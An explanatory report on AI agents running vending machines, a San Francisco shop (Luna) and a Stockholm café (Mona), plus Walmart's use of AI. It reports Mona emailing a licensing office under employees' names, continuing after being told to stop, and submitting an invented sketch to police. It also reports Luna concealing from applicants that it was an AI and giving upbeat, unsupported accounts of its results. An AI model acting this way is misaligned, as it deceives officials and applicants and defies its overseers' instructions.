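Vendo did fail to keep track of its orders when dozens of requests came in at once. Petersson conceded that the agent is very good with a single task but "gets a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred in parallel. Ordinary ticketing software, which queues requests and marks each one as open or closed, might solve much of this. Until something does, the weakness matters more for a company with a hundred machines than for one fridge, because the company has many things going wrong at the same time.

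### What people still did

The published accounts from 2025 show people doing six kinds of work around the agents:

| Work | What people did |
|---|---|
| Stocking | Andon Labs and office staff filled the fridges. In the newsroom, Stern received the goods, loaded them and logged them, because the machine had no sensors. |
| Purchases | A person completed the final step of each order at Andon Labs' machines. In the second phase at Anthropic, Claudius still had no means of paying. |
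| Refunds | Andon Labs paid them by hand. |
| Outgoing messages | A reviewer stopped an email in which an agent asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to license algorithms to a vending business. |
| Monitoring | Andon Labs' staff read almost every conversation with customers, and other AI models searched the rest of the agents' output for trouble. |
| Rescues | People questioned the happy hour, stopped the onion contract, and took control back after Claudius announced that an employee had been elected chief executive. |

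An AI can run a vending business even if people do the physical work of stocking. Robots may soon do that work too. In November 2026 the Chinese company Agibot had six robots work in a convenience store for a 24-hour demonstration, doing tasks that ranged from filling shelves to preparing food, according to Vending Times' *Agibot puts six robots through 24-hour convenience store test* (2026).

Approving purchases, stopping emails and cancelling sales are all interventions, in which a person corrects, approves or replaces a decision of the AI manager. The agents also depended on people responding quickly. When Andon Labs' staff took more than half an hour to deal with some refunds, an AI chief executive running on Claude Sonnet 4 filled its notes with declarations of a "nuclear" payment crisis and created a series of useless tasks.

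Neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs has said how many human interventions a machine needed per week, or how quickly that number fell. It would be a better measure than profits of how close AI is to running a business without human managers, because a few well-timed interventions can turn a large monthly loss into a profit.

Around the start of May 2026, Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reported that the machine at Anthropic was running autonomously and that Andon Labs also had machines at OpenAI and xAI. Blockworks quotes Andon Labs as saying that running vending machines had become "too easy" for the models. But there seem to be no audited accounts for any of the machines, and no profit figures from after June 2026. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) notes that in September Andon Labs opened Pion, the platform it runs its businesses on, to outsiders through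 a waiting list. If outside owners use it for vending, they may eventually publish results that don't depend on Andon Labs' word.

### How ordinary operators use AI

Most vending companies use AI to advise their managers. In *How AI is making vending smarter* (Slawsky, 2026), the food-service company Aramark names restocking and demand forecasts as the biggest daily gains, and says it also uses AI to spot failing equipment early. Other uses include planning drivers' routes so that they visit only the machines that need filling. *Nayax adds AI tools to its MoMa vending operations app* (VendingMarketWatch, 2026) describes a phone app that helps operators monitor sales and manage stock.

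Much of this is prediction from sales records, which is more like the formulas that beat four of the five agents in AutoVend than like an agent haggling with wholesalers. It also covers parts of the trade that aren't involved in running an office fridge. Matthew Rauls, whose company Red Hawk Vending has more than 100 machines around Atlanta, expects AI to bring sales, stock, routes, repairs and purchasing together into one clear picture over the next three to five years, with operators still the ones using it.

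Slawsky thinks software could eventually order products, negotiate with distributors and send gig workers to fill the machines. Many older machines lack the sensors and connections it would need. New equipment is expensive, and small operators may struggle to wait the six to twelve months it takes to pay off. A vending company could therefore have good reasons to keep its human managers for years after an agent could replace them.

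### Is vending at "zero years"?

Petersson's estimate of when AI would be permitted to run vending was already true in 2025, since none of the accounts mentions a special licence for an AI-run office fridge. The restrictions came from the owners. Anthropic deliberately kept the agent from paying for anything, so that it would always have to check with a person first.

The estimate is wrong about the date of adoption. Andon Labs had seven machines in August 2025 and has added others since, while Red Hawk, a modest regional operator, has more than 100 run by people. There is no sign in the trade press that operators are about to hand over their businesses to AI.

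It is harder to judge how well AI can run a vending business. Petersson told Fortune that the machine at Anthropic was doing so well after six months that it became boring, and that by June 2026 humans could hardly have done much better. But six months after the first trial was autumn 2025, when Andon Labs had just called its agents unready and the newsroom was about to bankrupt one. That December, Anthropic wrote that Claudius was "not quite" ready for other workplaces. Still, the loss-making weeks had largely ended by then, and the models have improved a great deal since, so Petersson may well be right about June 2026. Nobody outside the two companies can check. Even full accounts wouldn't show how the AI compares with humans, because none of the published trials put a human manager in charge of a similar fridge.

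The claim is also easier to believe of a fridge than of a company. A single fridge with a few hundred possible customers can earn only a limited amount, so once an agent keeps it full and charges more than it pays, even a brilliant human could earn little more. In Andon Labs' simulation, where a good manager can gain much more by bargaining and choosing suppliers well, the best model earned about a quarter of what Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could.

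"Zero years" is therefore plausible for an agent that manages one office fridge, with well-meaning customers and someone to approve the orders. But Petersson said "a vending machine company", which has to win sites, plan routes and keep dozens of machines working at once. The best evidence that an agent could manage that is a simulation of 20 machines in which GPT-6.1 Sol beat the formulas. No one has yet reported an agent doing it with real machines.

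## Andon Market, a San Francisco shop with an AI manager

A shop is harder to manage than an office fridge because it has staff who may turn up late, monthly rent, and potential customers who can walk past. Andon Labs opened one, Andon Market, on San Francisco's Union Street in April 2026 and put an AI agent called Luna in charge. The shop has lost money so far. Luna made its best-known decision, to dismiss a worker, only after people had prompted it more than once.

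### What Luna decided and what people did

Petersson and Backlund signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account, gave Luna a debit card and told it to make a profit, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). Luna ran at first on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Blooloop's *Andon Market* quotes Andon Labs as saying that Luna could "do whatever it wanted" with the space.

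Luna designed the brand, commissioned a mural, set the prices and opening hours, and stocked the shelves with books, candles, prints, games and branded merchandise. It runs the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026). To buy something, customers pick up a wired telephone and talk to Luna. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) reports that in April they also had to do this to learn what anything cost, because the goods had no price tags and the staff did not know the prices.

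Luna also hired the staff. It advertised on the job site Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone, and offered some work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. It told applicants it was an AI if they asked, but did not always tell the others. Luna said that mentioning this in a job listing would "likely deter good applicants".

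People made some of the largest decisions before Luna started. Andon Labs chose the premises, agreed the rent and obtained all the permits, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*. The company is also the staff's legal employer. Fortune (2026) reports that the staff have guaranteed pay and full legal protections, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. According to The Next Web, Petersson said the company would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision.

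The shop's staff do the physical work and some of the managing. One clerk told the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, which Slashdot quotes, that it was almost as if he ran the store himself, alongside "an AI that has a checklist". Luna tracks deliveries and writes to suppliers. The clerk sometimes ignores its instructions to check something in the back room, because he would have to leave the sales floor unattended. Ignoring these instructions is also an intervention, but probably an unrecorded one.

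The same clerk called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility when employees needed time off. A part-time employee was more critical in Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026). He said the job was the easiest he had ever had and called his boss "a damn near non-entity".

### The money

By late April the shop had lost around $13,000, according to Accounting Today. Sources gives the same figure but describes it as money Luna had spent. The two differ because money spent on stock is not lost if the stock can still be sold.

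Luna gave a cheerful account of the shop in *On Running a Real Business*, a post it wrote 13 days into the venture. It claimed growing revenue, consignment deals, relationships with local artists and a new book club, but gave no sales figures to support the revenue claim. Consignment, in which the shop pays a supplier only when an item sells, is a sensible way for a new shop to limit its risk. Luna also complained of suppliers who stopped replying and tools that did not work.

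The early growth had not led to a profit by August, according to The Next Web, and Andon Labs said it had never expected one. In September, Andon Labs wrote that the shop was still losing money and named high rent and the cost of human staff as difficulties, according to technews's Japanese summary, *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (2026). The company also reported that management had improved considerably with each better model, and it expects the shop to make money eventually.

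A photograph from KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, a podcast episode published on 2 December 2026, shows the tablet on the shop's counter. The screen displays the model's name, Claude Fable 5.2, and the newest figure, $26,247.21, which has no label.

If the sum is Luna's bank balance, nearly three quarters of the original $100,000 is gone after less than eight months of trading. If it is the shop's total sales, they have averaged about $3,400 a month, less than half the rent. Neither reading suggests the shop is close to breaking even.

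By a rough estimate, the shop would need monthly sales of about $28,000 to break even, or 33 of its $28 mugs every day. This assumes that goods cost the shop half of what customers pay and that fixed costs are about $14,100 a month. Those fixed costs are the rent plus about $6,600 for two full-time workers on San Francisco's minimum wage, about $19 an hour. The estimate leaves out payroll taxes and the cost of running the model. When IEEE Spectrum spoke to the clerk an hour into his shift, two people had come in, and both had left with free pins and stickers without buying anything.

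The $100,000 could not have covered the rent for the whole lease, which comes to $270,000. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the rent and wages come out of Luna's budget or Andon Labs pays them separately. If Luna only has to earn back the price of the stock, the goal is modest, but covering the rent of a Union Street shop as well would be hard for anybody selling candles and board games.

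### The dismissal

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired an employee. The company said this was the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had done so. Published accounts agree on the main steps, though most of them draw on the company's own write-up.

Luna wrote an employee handbook six days before it hired the employee. Under its rules, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness after that could lead to dismissal. The employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. On one of those 17, the employee was working alone and the shop opened 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded only six of the late arrivals, according to TechFeed. The employee also bought snacks on the company card, ignored instructions and left the sales floor without permission.

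According to Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, Luna responded to some of this by issuing escalating warnings and arranging extra training over several months. But it never applied its own rules, because the handbook had dropped out of its working memory. At this employee's rate of lateness, the third late arrival would have come after about four shifts.

An agent can forget a rule that is still stored on its computer, because the model does not see a document from months earlier unless the agent looks it up. The agent won't look unless it suspects that the document exists. Luna probably saw a message about one late employee each morning, and it is kind to forgive a single late arrival. The pattern becomes obvious only when someone looks at all 17 together.

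Eventually an Andon Labs employee did that for it. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), an article from the business magazine Inc., reports that the company told Luna to run "a deep memory search" for its guidelines, and then to consider whether the worker was "really the right fit". Luna found the handbook and recommended a formal warning. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* adds that the Andon Labs employee then told Luna that the worker had already received warnings. Luna then agreed to dismiss the worker. Luna had issued warnings itself, so it seems to have lost track of them as well as the policy.

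Luna advised delivering the news in a conversation, so a human had to do it. People at Andon Labs reviewed, accepted and carried out the recommendation.

The claim that an AI fired a human therefore overstates what Luna did. A person noticed the problem, told Luna where to look, hinted at the answer, corrected its first recommendation and carried out the second. Luna contributed the written policy and a judgement that most managers would have reached from the same facts. Even that judgement is weak evidence, because language models tend to go along with what a question suggests, and asking whether somebody is "really the right fit" suggests that they are not.

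Andon Labs replayed the situation with other models and found that the most advanced ones would have reached the same verdict, while weaker ones hesitated more. This suggests that strong models can weigh a case once somebody has assembled it. Luna failed to open the case unprompted, and the replay does not show that any of the other models would have done so.

California law allowed an earlier dismissal, since employers there can dismiss most workers at any time for any lawful reason. The employee's colleague did not object. He told Pirate Wires that the person had been unreliable and strange to work with, and he was more worried that Luna was not running the shop profitably. Petersson said a human manager "would have fired this person much earlier". Luna's leniency towards the latecomer may well reflect the same trait as the flexibility about time off that the clerk liked.

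Petersson does not expect this leniency to last. He told Inc. that developers are increasingly training models to be more ruthless and to follow goals, and that letting such models fire people might lead to a future humans don't want. The risk at Andon Market is limited for now, because a company with a reputation to protect employs the staff and reviews the AI's decisions. An ordinary owner who bought the same software to save money on managers would have less reason to check each decision.

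### The failures, sorted by cause

Two doctors from the digital psychiatry division of Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, visited the shop in June and tried to buy two mugs. Luna was offline. The employee on duty could not accept cash, a card or any payment app because nobody had authorised staff to do so. The doctors then spent about two weeks trying to pay by email. Payment links failed, Luna's instructions contradicted one another, and some messages got no reply. The mugs eventually arrived broken.

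Several things went wrong in that one sale, and only the last was a physical accident. The same is true of the shop's other known failures, most of which The Next Web collected:

| Cause | What happened | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Luna forgot its attendance policy. The day after opening, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether somebody could come in. | Ordinary scheduling software with automatic alerts |
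| Initiative | Luna took no formal action over the lateness until a person told it to look into the matter. | A fixed monthly review of each employee |
| Taste and quantities | Luna kept ordering candles. It bought 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put the other 999 out on the shop floor. | Order limits, and closer attention to what sells |
| Perception and images | Luna repeatedly took an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked the clerk to remove it. It drew its own logo slightly differently each time. | A saved note about the cover, and one master file for the logo |
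| Tools | Luna was offline when customers wanted to pay, and its payment links failed. It chose a painter based in Afghanistan, apparently because of a location menu on the review site Yelp. | A till that works without the agent, and a check of the painter's address |
| Law and fair hiring | Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI. SFist's headline accused it of paying women less. | Written hiring and pay rules, and a lawyer's review |
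| Physical mishap | The doctors' mugs broke. | Better packaging |

Some of these failures could have more than one explanation. The agent may have bought too many candles because it has poor taste or because it forgot what it had already ordered. The unanswered emails could come from a lack of initiative or from a fault in the software.

The accusation of unequal pay is the most serious and the least certain. Accounts differ on whether Luna had hired two people or three, and with so few employees, a pay gap could reflect experience or how each person negotiated. But California's equal pay law requires employers to justify paying men and women differently for similar work. Andon Labs is the employer, so it would have to justify a wage that its agent agreed to.

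Luna's taste in stock is harder to judge than a lost staff rota. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) described a boutique with "mediocre home decor", and SFist found the range both bizarre and boring. Many human shopkeepers get similar reviews, but a language model may be especially prone to them because it learns from an enormous amount of text and tends to produce typical answers. The typical answer to what a small boutique should sell is candles, prints and mugs. Customers can buy those anywhere, so they need another reason to come in, and at Andon Market the main one is that an AI manages the shop.

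Few of the remedies in the table require a more intelligent model. Scheduling programs that flag a third late arrival have existed for years. But Luna had a payment card and internet access, so it could have bought one itself. A competent human manager who lost the rota on the second day would take steps to prevent a repeat. Good managers recognise their own weaknesses and arrange the work around them, and Luna showed little sign of doing so.

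In published accounts, problems with memory, initiative and unreliable tools caused the shop more trouble than regulators or accidents did, which bears on Fortune's explanation of Petersson's estimates. These accounts probably understate the physical problems, because clerks don't write to journalists about wiping up a spill or moving a badly placed shelf, while something as odd as a thousand toilet covers is more likely to be reported. Andon Labs had also dealt with the permits before Luna started, so the shop did not test whether an agent could obtain them, and Andon Labs' café in Stockholm is a better test of that.

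### How much one shop can prove

Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing the start-up behind it, and admits that covering the dismissal helps the company do that. The criticism is fair, since Andon Labs gains attention whether Luna succeeds or fails, and a funny failure may attract more of it than a dull success. The errors are still real, though, and if anything the publicity inflates the shop's sales, because some visitors come to see the AI and buy a mug as a souvenir. Luna conceded in its April post that novelty would not sustain a three-year lease.

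The losses are weak evidence of Luna's ability, because nobody has run a similar shop with a human manager for comparison. Many new boutiques with human owners lose money in their first year, and Luna did not choose its site or rent. A good human manager with the same $100,000 might have lost less, or might have spent it faster on better fittings and more staff.

The individual errors are more informative because they can be judged without a second shop for comparison. A manager should know who is working tomorrow and make sure staff can take payments when the phone line is down. By that standard, Luna managed less well than an ordinary human in the spring and summer of 2026. Petersson's own remark about the late employee supports this.

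It is less clear how far the result applies to current models. Luna has changed models at least twice. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in April, and the tablet in KQED's photograph shows Claude Fable 5.2. For the dismissal in August, The Next Web names Sonnet 4.6, while Inc. and TechFeed name Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 is more likely, because two accounts agree on it and Andon Labs regularly upgrades its agents. The months of forgiven lateness may therefore have begun under one model and continued under another. Changing the model is like replacing the manager, except that the new model has only the records that the old one left and that it can find.

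Andon Labs says that management has improved with each change, but it has not published figures showing by how much. The incidents with the lost rota and the Afghan painter happened in the shop's first weeks or earlier, so it would be unfair to judge Fable 5.2 by them, but the failure to act on the lateness is more recent.

Luna is also held back by its set-up, because Andon Labs has deliberately not built the best system it could. A retailer that wanted to succeed would give its agent a proper stock system, a rota program and a till that works on its own, which would remove several rows of the table. Andon Market is therefore better evidence about what a language model does with a few general tools than about the best AI manager possible in 2026.

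Andon Labs could run a fairer test without much expense. It could put a human in charge for three months with the same staff, budget and premises, then hand the shop back to Luna. Or it could hire an experienced shopkeeper to record each week what they would order, charge and change, without acting on any of it, and compare those decisions with Luna's. Either way, publishing the number of human interventions alongside sales would help. There is time for this, since the lease runs into 2029 and Petersson's date for a company like Walmart is June 2028.

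## Andon Café in Stockholm and the permits it needed

Andon Labs left most of the official paperwork for its Stockholm café to the AI manager, an agent called Mona. This makes the café the clearest small test so far of whether regulation holds such agents back. Mona opened the café about five weeks after receiving its budget. Mona's worst trouble with an authority came from emails it sent under other people's names. The café has lost money, but for reasons that have little to do with permits.

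### The set-up

Andon Labs signed a lease on Norrbackagatan, in the Vasastan district, and handed it to an AI agent called Mona. Petersson wrote in *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm* that the company wanted to repeat its San Francisco experiment and "add European bureaucracy". Mona ran on Google's Gemini and had a budget of just over $21,000, according to Brooks's (2026) Associated Press report, *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish*. Andon Labs told Mona to make a profit, be friendly and easygoing, and ask if it needed more tools.

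Mona made a list of tasks from the lease, in order of urgency. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* names the food registration, the landlord's approvals and the deadline for a $13,000 deposit among the critical tasks. Mona then arranged electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers and advertised for baristas. The café opened on 18 April 2026, according to Business Today's *Meet Mona, the AI running a real cafe in Stockholm* (2026).

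### The company and the food registration

An AI agent cannot own a business in Sweden or sit on a company's board, so a company run by people has to own any business the agent manages. The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot* notes that the café's website names this company as Vectorview AB. Business Today lists tax registration among the paperwork Mona handled, but nobody credits Mona with founding the company. These legal limits hardly hinder the agent's owners, who would need a company whoever managed the café.

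To serve food, a Swedish café only has to register with its municipality before it opens, and inspectors normally visit afterwards. Most reports call this registration a food permit. Brooks writes that Mona secured it, and Euronews (2026) reports the same, citing Andon Labs. Neither mentions any difficulty.

This simple procedure is consistent with Petersson's remark that café permits come much faster in Stockholm than in San Francisco. Stockholm was therefore an easier test than "European bureaucracy" suggests. An agent would not necessarily need more skill in a slower city, since waiting four months is no harder than waiting two weeks, but the owner would pay rent on an empty café in the meantime.

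### BankID and the police permit

Swedes identify themselves to public authorities with BankID, an electronic ID that banks issue to individual customers and that works as both a login and a signature. Mona cannot have one, and a person who lent theirs to an agent would break the bank's terms. So when an official service requires BankID, someone at Andon Labs has to log in and sign.

This obstacle is an identity check, so a more capable model would face it too. If a person signs whatever the agent has prepared, it takes them perhaps a minute per form. But if they read and correct the form first, they are doing part of the manager's job.

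Outdoor seating in Sweden requires a permit from the police. Mona could apply for it online without BankID, according to the Andon Labs post that the programmer Willison quotes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026). Mona drew and submitted a sketch of the street outside the café, though it had never seen the street. The police returned the application for revision but eventually granted the permit. Mona could have avoided the delay by asking a barista for a photograph and some measurements.

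### The alcohol licence

Swedish municipalities check anyone who wants to serve alcohol much more closely. *Licences to serve alcohol* (2022), a guide to the national rules from Huddinge Municipality, a suburb of Stockholm, describes the licence as "an act of trust on the part of society". The licensee is accountable for following the rules. The licensee or another responsible person must also be on the premises whenever staff serve alcohol, and an AI agent cannot be physically present.

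Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing office under employees' names. According to PYMNTS, it did so again after Andon Labs told it to stop. It may have expected officials to take a person more seriously than an AI, or it may have lost track of the instruction, as it did with much else. An official who received such an email would think that the named employee had written it and was responsible for it.

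The law would have required a human licensee no matter how well Mona behaved, but an honest agent could have prepared the application and asked a person to submit it. Brooks says Mona secured permits for food handling and outdoor seating, but doesn't list one for alcohol.

Mona gave authorities false information with both the invented sketch and the borrowed names, each time through a channel that did not check who was writing. BankID would probably have stopped the emails, because the employee whose name Mona was using would have had to sign. That check would have protected the officials and the employees here, though it can seem like a nuisance for AI managers.

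Willison thinks it unethical to let an agent take up the time of people who never agreed to the experiment. He objects to the police having to deal with the sketch and to the emails headed "EMERGENCY" that Mona sent suppliers to cancel or change orders. He wants a person to approve any outgoing action that affects others. The harm from one café is small, but a police force that received such sketches from hundreds of agents might well start requiring BankID, and agents could then no longer make those applications alone. Approving every message would also mean dozens of interventions a week, so the business would be far from running without human managers.

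### Hiring and working hours

Mona advertised on LinkedIn and Indeed, interviewed the applicants and chose the staff. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) describes how it hired the barista Kajetan Grzelczak. The advertisement's first line said that an AI was doing the hiring, a fact the agent at Andon Market had been reluctant to reveal. About 30 people applied. Mona passed over those with doctorates and picked Grzelczak, who had made coffee for four years.

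That was a sensible choice, but a rejected applicant might have had grounds to complain. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, and its preamble mentions online recruitment as an example. An employer can usually meet this requirement by having a person genuinely review the decision. It is not clear whether anyone at Andon Labs did. As the staff's formal employer, the company would have to answer the complaint.

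Mona also often messaged the baristas outside working hours, which Brooks calls "a workplace no-no in Sweden". Swedish law does not ban such messages outright, but employers have to guard against the strain of being always on call. An AI agent runs at all hours and does not automatically account for when staff are off, but ordinary software can easily hold its messages until the next shift.

### The labour inspection

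Petersson told Fortune that the café had passed a labour inspection. If so, that would be good evidence that an AI manager can meet the standards for employers in a country that takes them seriously.

The Swedish Work Environment Authority, Arbetsmiljöverket, keeps a public online register of its cases. A typical entry, *Inspektion inom Löpande tillsyn* (2025), covers a routine inspection of a roofing and building firm near Stockholm and lists the firm's name, its workplace, the case documents and the outcome ("closed"). A search of the register for Vectorview AB and for the café's address finds no such entry.

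This does not show that Petersson was wrong. The authority may have filed the case under another name, such as Andon Labs, or the visitors may have come from a different body, such as the municipality's food inspectors. But his word is the only evidence for the claim. Even if an inspection were confirmed, "passed" would overstate the result, because the authority does not certify workplaces. Its inspectors check conditions at the time and tell the employer what to fix.

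The opposite claim, that Mona broke labour law, has even weaker support. It appears in *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026), an entry in the incident database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The entry contradicts itself, since its summary lists concerns about labour rights but no direct harm so far, while the explanation below it refers to actual violations. An AI wrote the text, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as its official view. The late-night messages are the best-documented problem, and there is no sign that any authority has acted on them.

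### Eggs, tomatoes and a locked door

Mona's purchasing gave the baristas far more trouble than the regulators did. In the first week it ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling, so it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas put the oddest purchases, including 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and nine litres of coconut milk, on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them.

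Mona's mistakes in ordering bread were costlier. On some days it ordered far too much, and on others it missed the bakeries' deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

Hanna Petersson, of Andon Labs' technical staff, blames the model's limited working memory, which also caused problems for the agent at Andon Market. Limited memory explains the repeated orders well enough, but not the orders for eggs and tomatoes, which came from a poor understanding of what the kitchen could do and which ingredients belong in a sandwich.

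By June, Andon Labs had replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to compare how the two managed the café. Grzelczak told Nextgov/FCW that Mona used to be relaxed about everything but now checked stock down to the box and asked why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns. On the day of the visit, Mona had not ordered any cinnamon buns for the café, and most of the menu was unavailable. One visit is not enough to rank the two models, but it shows that the café still had stock problems under GPT-5.5.

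Mona also booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff, and scheduled a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday. The driver had no key or door code and nowhere to leave the boxes. Although the obstacle was physical, a manager could have foreseen it, because cafés are locked at that hour. Fortune's explanation for the differences between sectors does not cover predictable mistakes of this kind.

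### Did business boom?

PYMNTS based its headline about booming business on the café's first two weeks, when sales were 44,000 kronor (between $4,000 and $5,000), or about 3,100 kronor a day. If ingredients cost 30 per cent of sales and a single barista works a ten-hour day at about 200 kronor an hour, including the employer's contributions, about 200 kronor a day would remain for rent, electricity and the AI model. The opening was busy for a tiny café with a famous manager, but sales probably did not cover the costs.

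Sales also seem to have dropped quickly. Brooks reported total sales of just over $5,700 on 11 May, so the café had added at most about $1,700 in the nine days after those first two weeks. Unless the figure was several days old, daily sales had fallen by about half. Less than $5,000 of the budget remained, though Brooks notes that much of the spending was on one-time costs. If the $13,000 deposit came out of the budget, it would make up more than half of the spending, and Andon Labs may get it back.

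A screen in the café shows customers its finances. One day in June it showed 18,486 kronor left from a starting sum of 300,000, a fall of 94 per cent since 15 March. The balance had dropped by another 715 kronor before lunch that day. Even if it lost no more than that each day, the café would have run out of money within four weeks. Nextgov/FCW puts the starting sum at about $28,000, which is more than Brooks's figure, so Andon Labs may have added money.

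The café was still open in November, presumably because Andon Labs had put in more money. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, found that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. At 80 kronor per sale, ten sales bring in 800 kronor, enough to pay one barista for four hours before paying for the coffee.

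A human manager in Stockholm would probably cost more than 2,000 kronor per working day, so Mona may well be cheap for a manager, even though the model's bill is large relative to the café's takings. The café has too few customers to support any manager, and those who came in June had little reason to return because much of the menu was missing. As with the San Francisco shop, there is no human-run equivalent to compare it with.

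### Paperwork and accountability

The paperwork was a low barrier. An agent running on a spring 2026 model handled registrations, contracts and a police permit in about five weeks, and its main error, the sketch, had to be revised once. Later models should do better. The café is therefore some evidence against expecting regulatory complexity to cause long delays, at least in a trade where following most of the rules means filling in forms correctly.

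Accountability is harder to automate. Emrah Karakaya, an economist at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, asked Brooks who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. Under Swedish law, the company that operates the café is responsible for food safety and taxes, and the employer is responsible for working conditions. A person has to sign with BankID, and a person has to be present when staff serve alcohol. A better model would not remove any of these requirements, because they exist so that the authorities have somebody to fine, sue or ban from the trade.

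The permit requirements did not keep the café closed, because Andon Labs was willing to take responsibility for Mona. In that sense, an AI-managed café is already permitted in Stockholm. Health care has many more licences that depend on trust in a named person, so whoever signed for an AI there would have to take on much more responsibility.

The delay that accountability causes for AI managers therefore depends on how far the people responsible can trust the agent's work without checking it. Andon Labs has about ten employees, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, and one who lives near the café helps with the till and technical problems. The company can take responsibility for one small café as an experiment. The owner of 500 cafés would need people to take responsibility for all of them, and after the emails to the licensing office, those people would want to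 read what the agent sends in their names.

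## Large retail: what running a chain like Walmart involves

Large retail chains have used software to work out their orders for decades, and in field trials the managers who overruled it often made things worse. This makes Petersson's estimate of "maybe two years" for "a Walmart or something" more plausible than the losses at Andon Market would suggest, but the rest of the job is harder to hand over to AI. The best AI agent in a recent supermarket simulation lost money, and Walmart says its staff will keep overseeing prices and its workforce will stay about the same size.

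### The scale

Walmart took in $713.2 billion in the year to the end of January 2026, or nearly $2 billion a day, according to Walmart's *Annual Report 2026* (2026). It runs 4,611 Walmart shops and 601 Sam's Club warehouses in the United States, and 5,743 shops in 18 other countries. Goods reach them through 192 distribution sites in the United States and 179 elsewhere. The company employs about 2.1 million people, 1.6 million of them in the United States.

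In Walmart's *Morgan Stanley Technology, Media & Telecom Conference 2026* (2026), Daniel Danker, the executive in charge of speeding up the company's use of AI, says a typical supercentre carries 150,000 to 180,000 items. A thousand supercentres would have at least 150 million combinations of item and shop, and the chain has to decide how much stock to keep for each. AutoVend, the simulation of a vending company, had about 27,000 combinations of product and machine, from 1,372 products and 20 machines. People cannot make 150 million decisions by hand, so a chain of this size needs automation.

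Most of Walmart's staff do not manage anything. About 92 per cent of its American employees are paid by the hour, which leaves roughly 128,000 on salaries, including store managers, buyers, engineers and lawyers. This is only a rough guide to who manages, because some hourly staff supervise others and many salaried staff supervise nobody. An AI that made the management decisions would mostly do the work of the salaried group, while well over a million people would continue to fill shelves and serve customers.

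### Who decides what

Running a chain involves at least seven kinds of decision: what to buy and from whom, what to charge, how much to restock, how to move the goods, who works when, how to run each shop, and what strategy the company should pursue next.

Restocking and logistics are the most automated parts of running a large chain. Gross (2026) reports in *Walmart bets on AI and digital twins to shape its supply chain* that Walmart's supply chain team was using predictive models long before the company gave AI tools to the rest of its staff. The team now also uses digital twins, computer models of a physical network on which planners can test a change before making it. According to CIO Dive, executives told investors that automation, especially of inventory, had helped the company raise sales despite tariffs. Walmart reported in its *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that inventory grew by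 2.6 per cent in the last quarter of the financial year, about half as fast as sales. This is consistent with good stock control, though strong demand would have helped too.

Buying is less automated. Walmart's buyers, whom it calls merchants, choose products, find suppliers and negotiate with them. In March 2025 Walmart introduced Wally, an assistant built on the company's sales data (Walmart, 2025). A bread merchant studying how to meet demand for high-protein products used to run separate reports on shops, regions, online sales and rival brands. Wally can produce the analysis from a typed question, and can suggest why a product is selling badly. The merchant still makes the decision, but Walmart says it wants Wally eventually to act "autonomously on the merchant's behalf within configurable guardrails", carrying out the small steps of a strategy that the merchant has chosen. This is Walmart's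 clearest statement that it intends to pass some management decisions to an agent, though it has given no date.

A fashion tool called Trend-to-Product cuts the time needed to bring a garment to the shops by up to 18 weeks, according to Walmart (2025), and AI customer support agents increasingly settle complaints without a person.

Pricing has attracted the most public attention, because Walmart is replacing its paper price tags with digital labels that a central system can change. About 2,300 of its American shops had them in March 2026, and Modern Retail's *‘It’s not our approach’* (2026) reports that the company plans to have them in all of its American shops by the end of the year. Walmart says in *Pricing* that the labels change how it displays prices, not how it sets them. Employees review price changes and send the approved ones to the labels, usually outside opening hours, according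 to Walmart's *How the Shelf Got Smarter and Our Jobs Got Easier* (2026).

In September 2026 John Furner, the chief executive, promised customers that Walmart would not base prices on who they are or on the time of day. Staff will continue to oversee prices, according to *Walmart rules out personalised pricing, including by its AI assistant* (Dina, 2026). The promise rules out one use of AI in pricing, but an algorithm could still propose every price in the shop. Human approval might then mean very little, because Walmart could truthfully call the process "people led" whether an employee checked each price or accepted the whole list. If a shop had 2,000 price changes in a week, spending ten seconds on each would take about five and a half hours, while accepting the whole list would take a minute.

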